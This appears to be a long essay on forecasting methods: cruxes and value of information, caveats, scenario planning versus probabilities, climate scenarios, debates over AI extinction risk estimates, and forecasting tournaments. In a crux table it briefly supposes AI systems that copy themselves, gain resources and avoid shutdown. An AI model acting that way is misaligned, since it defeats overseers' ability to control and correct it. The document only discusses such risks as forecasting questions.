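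Naming in advance what would change the forecast makes it harder to explain away bad news later. ODNI asks analysts to identify indicators that would alter their uncertainty. The fusion forecaster already has one, which is whether a pilot plant sells power by 2035. The forecast is 70% if one does and 20% if none does. If none has by the end of 2035 and the forecaster still says 40%, readers can ask what else has changed. Because these conditional forecasts must average out to today's forecast, a forecaster who can think only of events that would raise the number has probably set it too low.

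Another exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, is to imagine that the forecast has failed and explain why. Suppose it is 2056 and fusion supplies 0.1% of the world's electricity. Perhaps the reactors worked, but solar power and batteries had become so cheap that nobody ordered a second reactor. The story's five steps did not include competition from other technologies, so working on those steps would not have revealed it. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people produced more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. More reasons don't guarantee a better forecast, though, and imagining only failures could make failure seem too likely, just as a detailed success story does for success. It seems wise to imagine both success and failure before choosing any numbers, because in Ferretti's experiments, thinking about alternatives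 did little once people had made an estimate.

A public record of errors shows which kinds of steps a forecaster tends to get wrong. *AI 2027* is a good model because it has dated updates and a paid bounty for mistakes. Records can also reveal a shared bias. In a 2022 tournament, experts predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone using these groups' dates for other AI milestones should at least consider moving them earlier.

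### Finding out where people disagree

Forecasters may misidentify the weak link in their own reasoning, and opponents can help test their account of it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

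The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, started with a median forecast of 0.10%. The 11 "concerned" participants, who included AI safety researchers, started at 25%. They read background material, debated online and had regular video calls in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Some of that change did not come from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI.

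Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The researchers therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds, and most of these would be answered by 2030. They collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, and participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of four.

A good crux has to be able to go either way, and the answer has to matter. The researchers measured this with "value of information", which can be expressed as the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

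H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The fusion forecaster's 40% gives an uncertainty of 0.673. Learning the answer to the pilot-plant question should, on average, reduce that by 19%, to 0.4 × H(70%) + 0.6 × H(20%), or 0.545.

The researchers found no such question for AI. Among participants' own best cruxes by 2030, the median value was 9.5% for skeptics and 5.3% for the concerned group. The table shows what the median member of each group expected to believe after learning some of the answers.

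| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
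| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

(Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.)

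Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would assume their trusted peers had seen important new evidence. That is reasonable, but it does little to locate the weak link in their reasoning, because a skeptic who would change their mind if superforecasters did still hasn't explained what would persuade the superforecasters.

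The question about testers finding dangerous abilities was more useful. Skeptics put the chance of a yes at only 1%, but a yes would have multiplied their estimate by ten. Many of them distrusted theoretical arguments about AI and wanted demonstrations. This was the best question the project found for bringing the two groups together, but for a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

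Part of the reason is that someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect it to move far. If they saw more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, their estimate would already have to be above 0.1%. The two groups also agreed about much of the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, skeptics gave a 30% chance of a severe AI disaster, defined broadly to include a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The weak link in their reasoning was largely the speed of change, and by 2030 there would be little evidence about the slower path.

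The small numbers deserve caution. One question was about two events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, a yes would have raised the median concerned participant's forecast to 37%. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting point. Participants may have disagreed about whether such events were a sign of danger or a warning that would lead governments to act.

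Participants could also name a surprising event that would hardly change their forecasts. The concerned group saw a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the skeptics saw a 20% chance, but neither group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depended much on whether this happened.

Opponents in adversarial collaborations often fail to persuade each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents, and about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs. Another 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as having learned when each side's theory applies.

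A list of conditional questions may also miss the real disagreement. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often divide up the world differently, so one person's central question has no place in another's thinking. It suggests filling in your own probabilities for someone else's breakdown of the problem, as Soares and Lifland did with Carlsmith's premises. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates about AI, instead sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Sorting them this way is a useful first check, because forecasts can't settle disagreements about definitions.

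### Choosing better questions

The institute also tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those forecasters usually answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and arranged them in a tree, with later events depending on earlier ones. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

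Eight skeptical superforecasters then compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions were more often about what AI would be able to do, while more of the interview questions were about harm and alignment.

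For 2030, the highest-scoring question among both superforecasters and experts was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, a yes would multiply the superforecasters' estimates by 13 and the experts' by 1.9. The superforecasters started from an average of 0.25%, compared with 17% for the experts, so their estimates had much more room to rise. One enthusiastic rater contributed a lot to the question's score. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing.

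The study also supports asking people directly what would change their minds. To shorten the list of questions, the researchers asked colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to choose on their behalf, but these choices predicted the experts' own ratings poorly. As a check, the researchers also included a question drawn at random from those that had scored badly, which was about AI making purchases on its own. The experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

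These results measure what people expect to learn. Nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### Doubts that change nothing

Forecasters can follow all of this advice and still include caveats only as a formality. For example, the caveat "Long-range forecasts are highly uncertain" applies to every such forecast, so it gives readers no reason to trust one less than another. It can also protect the forecaster, who takes the credit if the forecast succeeds and points to the caveat if it fails.

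A simple test is whether a stated doubt widens the distribution or shifts it. Suppose the fusion forecaster warns that the electricity grid may not cope with so many large plants. If there is a 20% chance of that, and it would cut the chance of success by 2055 from 40% to 10%, the forecast should fall to 34%:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the published figure is still 40% after the warning, either it already accounted for the problem, and the forecaster should say so, or the forecaster gave the warning only for appearance's sake.

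A real doubt can leave a forecast's probability unchanged. If a model gives 40% but might be too optimistic or too pessimistic, so that the right figure is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the average is still 40%. The forecaster should then show the doubt elsewhere, such as in a wider range of dates or a larger revision when new evidence arrives, because otherwise it has not affected the forecast.

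Very low probabilities often fail the test. Many participants in the *Roots of Disagreement* project stressed how unreliable long-range forecasts are, yet the lowest final estimate among the skeptics was 0.0001%, or one in a million. If the risk would be 1% were the skeptic's reasoning wrong, an estimate that low requires the chance of faulty reasoning to be less than one in 10,000, which is remarkable confidence in anyone's reasoning about the next 75 years.

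Forecasters may leave out real doubts because they fear losing their readers' trust. The evidence suggests that they lose little trust if they express the doubt precisely. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague verbal statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

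In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found a similar pattern for predictions. Across 11 studies, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice. Neither set of experiments involved forecasts decades ahead, which readers can't soon check. But a forecaster who worries about seeming weak would probably do better to give a range such as 30% to 95% and explain it than to say that nobody really knows.

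## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The advice to give a range and explain it assumes that forecasters have some basis for choosing one. Many scenario planners think no such basis exists for the far future, so they decline to say how likely any of their scenarios is. Critics reply that readers will then assign their own probabilities, often without noticing.

### Plausible but not probable

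Scenario planners argue that an unprecedented future has no past cases from which to calculate a probability. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, these planners believe there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each one is plausible. A common exercise starts with two big uncertainties, such as how strong China's economy and its political leadership will be in 30 years. Combining the extremes of each gives four futures. The planners take each future as given and work backwards to the events that could have produced it. They want managers to question their assumptions. Probabilities could make that harder, because a manager who hears that a future has a 5% chance may stop thinking about it.

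The energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that writing scenarios without probabilities tends to backfire. Morgan repeats the argument in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (2010), where he says that detailed storylines without probabilities often leave people overconfident and with too narrow a range of futures in mind. This happens partly because of the conjunction fallacy and partly because a detailed story makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Morgan also quotes Larry Gregory, a supporter of scenarios, who listed as one of their advantages that practitioners can use them to raise or lower a client's expectation that something will happen. Morgan thought this was almost certainly true and found it troubling.

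The evidence that scenarios narrow people's expectations is stronger for single scenarios than for sets, because most of the experiments gave people only one detailed possibility. When Tetlock's experts worked through many sub-scenarios for Canada, they gave too much probability to futures they had previously thought unlikely, which is closer to the opposite mistake.

Morgan concedes to the planners that a storyline fixing population, income and emissions for every year has a probability of zero, because it is one of infinitely many possible paths. But a range of outcomes can have a probability. There might be a 30% chance that emissions in 2050 will fall between two stated figures, and a storyline can illustrate one way of getting there. Planners could therefore assign a probability to the range that a scenario represents rather than to the storyline itself.

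### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published storylines about population, economic growth and technology up to 2100, with the greenhouse gas emissions that each would produce. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, had urged the group to estimate how likely each storyline was, but its members expressed "no preference" among them. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, Schneider (2001) accepted that leaving out probabilities avoided fruitless debate, but argued that policy analysts needed them to judge how serious the threat was. Without them, analysts would have to "work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves".

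The obvious way to get probabilities from a set of scenarios is to treat each one as equally likely, but the result then depends on how many scenarios of each kind the set contains. Suppose one of four storylines leads to more than 4°C of warming. Equal weighting gives that outcome a 25% chance. Adding two more versions of the hot storyline raises the chance to three in six, or 50%, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

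Some researchers did add probabilities. In *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios*, Dessai and Hulme fed preliminary versions of the scenarios into a simulation that also drew values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Drawing scenarios at random requires deciding how often to draw each one, which means assigning each a probability.

Ports and coastal cities have a practical reason to want probabilities, which a set of plausible stories doesn't provide. Morgan gives the example of a port operator about to build piers two metres above the water. The operator hardly cares whether the best estimate of sea-level rise is 0.3 or 0.5 metres, but would want to know that several experts see more than a 5% chance of the sea making the piers useless.

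Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, rejected Schneider's request in *Nature* two months later. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that social systems are fundamentally different. If a probability is a degree of belief, this objection isn't decisive, since people can have degrees of belief about events that happen only once. But emissions raise a special problem because they depend on what the forecast's readers decide to do.

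Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will tax carbon heavily. With the tax, low emissions have a 60% chance, and without it they have a 10% chance. The overall probability is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

A government deciding on the tax has little use for the 30%, because that figure includes a guess about its own decision. It needs the two conditional probabilities, 60% and 10%. Giving conditional probabilities answers much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection and still provides Schneider's policy analysts with numbers they can use.

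### The sceptical case on AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case against governments using probabilities of human extinction from AI. They don't object to companies using such probabilities, or to giving probabilities to unique events in principle. A government that restricts the release of AI models leaves people who would have benefited worse off, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs they could reasonably reject.

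A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a good record of judgement. The first two work for asteroid impacts, even though catastrophic ones are rare. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and use physics to work out what size would cause a global disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are poor guides to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system, and nobody has a theory from which to calculate the odds.

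Such probabilities therefore have to come from judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI before 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters' estimates ranged from nearly zero to 1%.

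Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' past scores can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second.

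Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one of them may simply get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only for events with a true chance below 1%. On those, the better forecaster gains about 0.0025 per question under the logarithmic score, with a typical spread of 0.05. The number of such questions needed, using the standard multiplier for 95%, is roughly

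(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080

So a tournament could detect this fault with about a thousand shared questions on rare events. That is still a lot of questions, and someone good at forecasting coups and floods might be bad at forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They accept that some biases could push the other way, but set those aside because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. A reader objected beneath the essay that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

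Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone in the debate already has a view of what will probably happen, including those who call the risk "negligible", and that numbers make these views easier to compare. She also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. News articles from the same weeks conflicted, and one published on 9 February said there would be no invasion.

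Wars have many precedents, so this success is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction. Another of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, how numbers can expose a contradiction that the word "negligible" would hide. In it, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate.

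The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the questions measure something that matters. Hickman thinks extinction forecasts are useful to policymakers largely because they identify the events that would come before a catastrophe.

### Choosing a policy without a precise number

A government that decides whether to act behaves as if the risk were above or below some level, even if it never names one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above

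10 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 1%

If the government rejects the rule only because of its cost, it is acting as if the chance were below 1%. But it might instead reject the rule because the wrong people would pay for it, so a decision doesn't always reveal a probability. The method also fails when the loss is too large. Some people consider extinction so bad that any probability above zero justifies almost any policy, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

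The government in this example only needs to know whether the chance is above 1%. Sometimes it doesn't need to know even that, because it can choose a policy that works tolerably well in many different futures. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes a book in which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed this approach. They reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable, and combine narrative scenarios with quantitative methods for making decisions. Analysts using such methods typically test a policy in a great many simulated futures, look for those in which it fails, and then try to improve it.

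Here is a small invented version for a government deciding how to prepare for fusion. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Fusion reaches 1% of electricity by 2055 | Between 2056 and 2085 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build magnet factories now | 100 | −20 | −60 |
| Fund a pilot plant and train engineers | 60 | 10 | −10 |
| Wait | 20 | 15 | 0 |

One way to choose a policy without probabilities is to compare regrets. A policy's regret in a future is the difference between its result and the best result any policy achieves in that future. The factories have a maximum regret of 60, which occurs if fusion comes very late or never. Waiting has a maximum regret of 80, which occurs if fusion comes early. The pilot plant has a maximum regret of 40, so it is the most robust choice by this measure.

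The choice still depends on which futures are on the list. If someone adds a future in which fusion succeeds spectacularly and the three policies earn 300, 120 and 40, the largest regrets become 60, 180 and 260. The factories now look best, however improbable the new future is. Deciding which futures are too unlikely to include therefore requires a judgement about probability.

Rough probabilities can be enough to choose a policy. The fusion forecaster gave the three original futures 40%, 35% and 25%. If the last two stay in the same ratio, the pilot plant has the highest expected benefit whenever the chance of success by 2055 is between about 15% and 49%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 20% and 45% would both recommend the pilot plant, even though they disagree a great deal about fusion.

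Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to choose AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their essay asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high. A fair test of robustness would include both cases.

Morgan suggests finding the edges of the range without writing detailed stories. Analysts list every development that could make a quantity very high, then every development that could make it very low, and have critics revise both lists. Vanessa Schweizer, a student of Morgan's, tried this for US electricity demand in 2050. Schweizer started with economic growth of 1.8% or 3.3% a year for 40 years, which multiplies the economy by about 2.0 or 3.7, then applied faster and slower declines in the electricity used per dollar of economic output, and finally made rough allowances for things like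 electric cars, air conditioning and desalination. The results are plausible bounds with no forecast between them. A power company would still want to know how likely demand is to go outside the bounds, so some probability is hard to avoid here too.

### What the tournaments found

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a Good Judgment Project experiment that compared training in scenarios with training in probability. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to get scenario training, probability training or no training, and to work alone, alone but with other people's forecasts visible, or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes. Participants then forecast political and economic events between September 2011 and April 2012, answering questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office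 by the end of the year.

The table gives average Brier scores at three points while a question is open. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
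| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Probability training beat scenario training overall, and both beat no training. Averaged across the three ways of working, scenario training improved the first week's score from 0.43 to 0.39 but made almost no difference after that. Probability training improved the first week's score to 0.37 and kept a lead of about 0.04 over no training until the end. Perhaps imagining different futures helps most when a question is new, before the news has ruled many of them out.

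Everyone had to give probabilities, so this did not test stories against numbers. The scenario group learned to imagine more possibilities and draw decision trees, but also that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must not add up to more than 100%. The probability group learned to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The results therefore favour one kind of training for forecasters over another, but they can't show whether a planner's set of stories would have helped anyone prepare for a surprise.

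The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. In the second year, the researchers dropped scenario training and tested probability training again, and it still helped. A 2025 reanalysis of four years of the tournament's data, using time-weighted scores, suggested that neither training nor teamwork may improve foresight by its definition.

Scoblic and Tetlock wrote in 2020 that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessers at three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues later found an exception at up to 25 years when they scored the forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The table compares experts and other forecasters with a rule that gives every country the average rate of change. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1.

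| Question | Experts | Other forecasters | Average rate for every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the country declare itself a nuclear power? | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.077 |
| Will its borders change, or part of it secede? | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Both groups beat the rule on both subjects, even though the rule used the real rates of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The experts' lead on nuclear weapons did not come from predicting proliferation more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

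These results count against the view that nobody can usefully put probabilities on events 25 years away. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the period was calm. Also, countries had already become nuclear powers before 1988, while a transformative technology may have no precedent.

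### Turning scenarios into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose using scenarios to choose questions for forecasters to answer. Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050 from a RAND report: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. "Will China be triumphant?" is too vague to pass the clairvoyance test, so analysts look for earlier events that would be more likely if China were heading toward one of these futures rather than another. For "triumphant China", they might ask whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023.

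Forecasters give each question a probability and keep it up to date. If the probabilities across a varied cluster of questions start to shift towards the same future, policymakers may want to adjust before any of the events happen. Intelligence agencies already watch for warning signs, but Scoblic and Tetlock think precise questions make it harder for people to see only what they expect. Varying the questions also makes one unimportant event less likely to mislead everyone.

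Neither of those events happened, which shows how hard it is to write informative questions. When an event is unlikely in every scenario, we learn almost nothing if it doesn't happen, though we would learn a lot if it did. Suppose a policymaker had given "triumphant China" a 25% chance, and thought growth above 10% had a 5% chance in that scenario and a 1% chance otherwise. When growth fell short, the policymaker should have lowered the probability of "triumphant China" only to 24%.

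In 2026, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND, with Hickman of Metaculus, set out a fuller procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. Fusion can serve as an example.

1. The organisers agree with the people who will use the forecast on the topic, the deadline and the decisions it should inform.
2. Planners write scenarios in the usual way. One might be the story of private companies and purchase guarantees, another a state programme, and a third a future in which fusion stalls.
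3. They break each scenario down into drivers, subdrivers and signals. In the private story, finance is a driver, government support for loans is a subdriver, and a signed purchase contract is a signal.
4. They turn the signals into precise questions, such as "Will any government sign a binding contract to buy electricity from a fusion plant by the end of 2030?", and keep those with the most value of information.
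5. They arrange the questions on a map that shows which signal and driver each one belongs to, and forecasters start work.
6. They feed the forecasts and the reasons for them back into the scenarios, and reconsider their assumptions when an answer surprises them.
7. They brief policymakers on the results, then repeat the exercise in time for the next round of planning.

The feedback step is the hardest to do well. Suppose the private story's general route has a 40% chance, and a contract by 2030 has a 50% chance if fusion takes that route and a 10% chance otherwise. The forecast for the contract should then be 26%. A signed contract would raise the private route to 77%, and no contract would lower it to 27%. If forecasters hear of promising negotiations and raise the contract's chance from 26% to 40%, the private route should rise to

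0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.47

A planner who refuses to give the private route any probability can't do this calculation. They can still say that the news supports the private story, but not by how much, and they have no safeguard against counting the same news twice when several signals depend on it. In that sense, combining the two methods requires planners to give up some of their original position.

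The authors call their method exploratory. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which produced it, has since ended, and RAND keeps the initiative's website as a read-only archive. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* takes the less ambitious approach of adding forecasting to methods that intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning.

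### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows how putting numbers on scenarios can go wrong. The institute launched the panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the first round, it asked about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

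Critics complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed rapid progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan and book a week's family holiday and make a song as good as a major record label's. Robots load the dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of all this happening by 2030 below one in a thousand, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

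The software part no longer looks ambitious, given how quickly AI's time horizon on software tasks has grown. The robot part is more doubtful. A scenario that combines the two leaves people unsure what to choose if one arrives and the other doesn't.

One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that the question had asked which scenario would match reality best, so someone who expected AI to stagnate could choose "slow". The author agreed that the report should have mentioned this wording, but said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. The author added that the question was not meant to cover extreme outcomes, for which other questions were better suited.

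This is a reasonable defence of the choice people faced, but the 28% is hard to interpret because it covers everything from no progress at all to the dishwashing robots. The number of options probably mattered too. If people gave a quarter of their weight to an equal split across the scenarios, as the decision analysts in Fox's study seemed to, adding a fourth scenario with almost no progress would have raised the total for slow progress or less by about four percentage points.

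The other complaint was that the 23% wasn't a probability, because it was a prediction of the panel's votes in 2030. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The best answer is then

0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.35

By the same reasoning, a panellist with those expectations who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. At least one panellist later said they had misread the question, so the average probably mixes answers to different questions.

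The Forecasting Research Institute had a good reason for asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Its researchers also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that their main findings did not depend on it. In its corrected report, the institute says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

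titotal, who had pressed for the correction, suggested asking panellists directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking separately how they expect the panel to vote. The institute could score only the second answer, but the first would tell readers what the experts believe.
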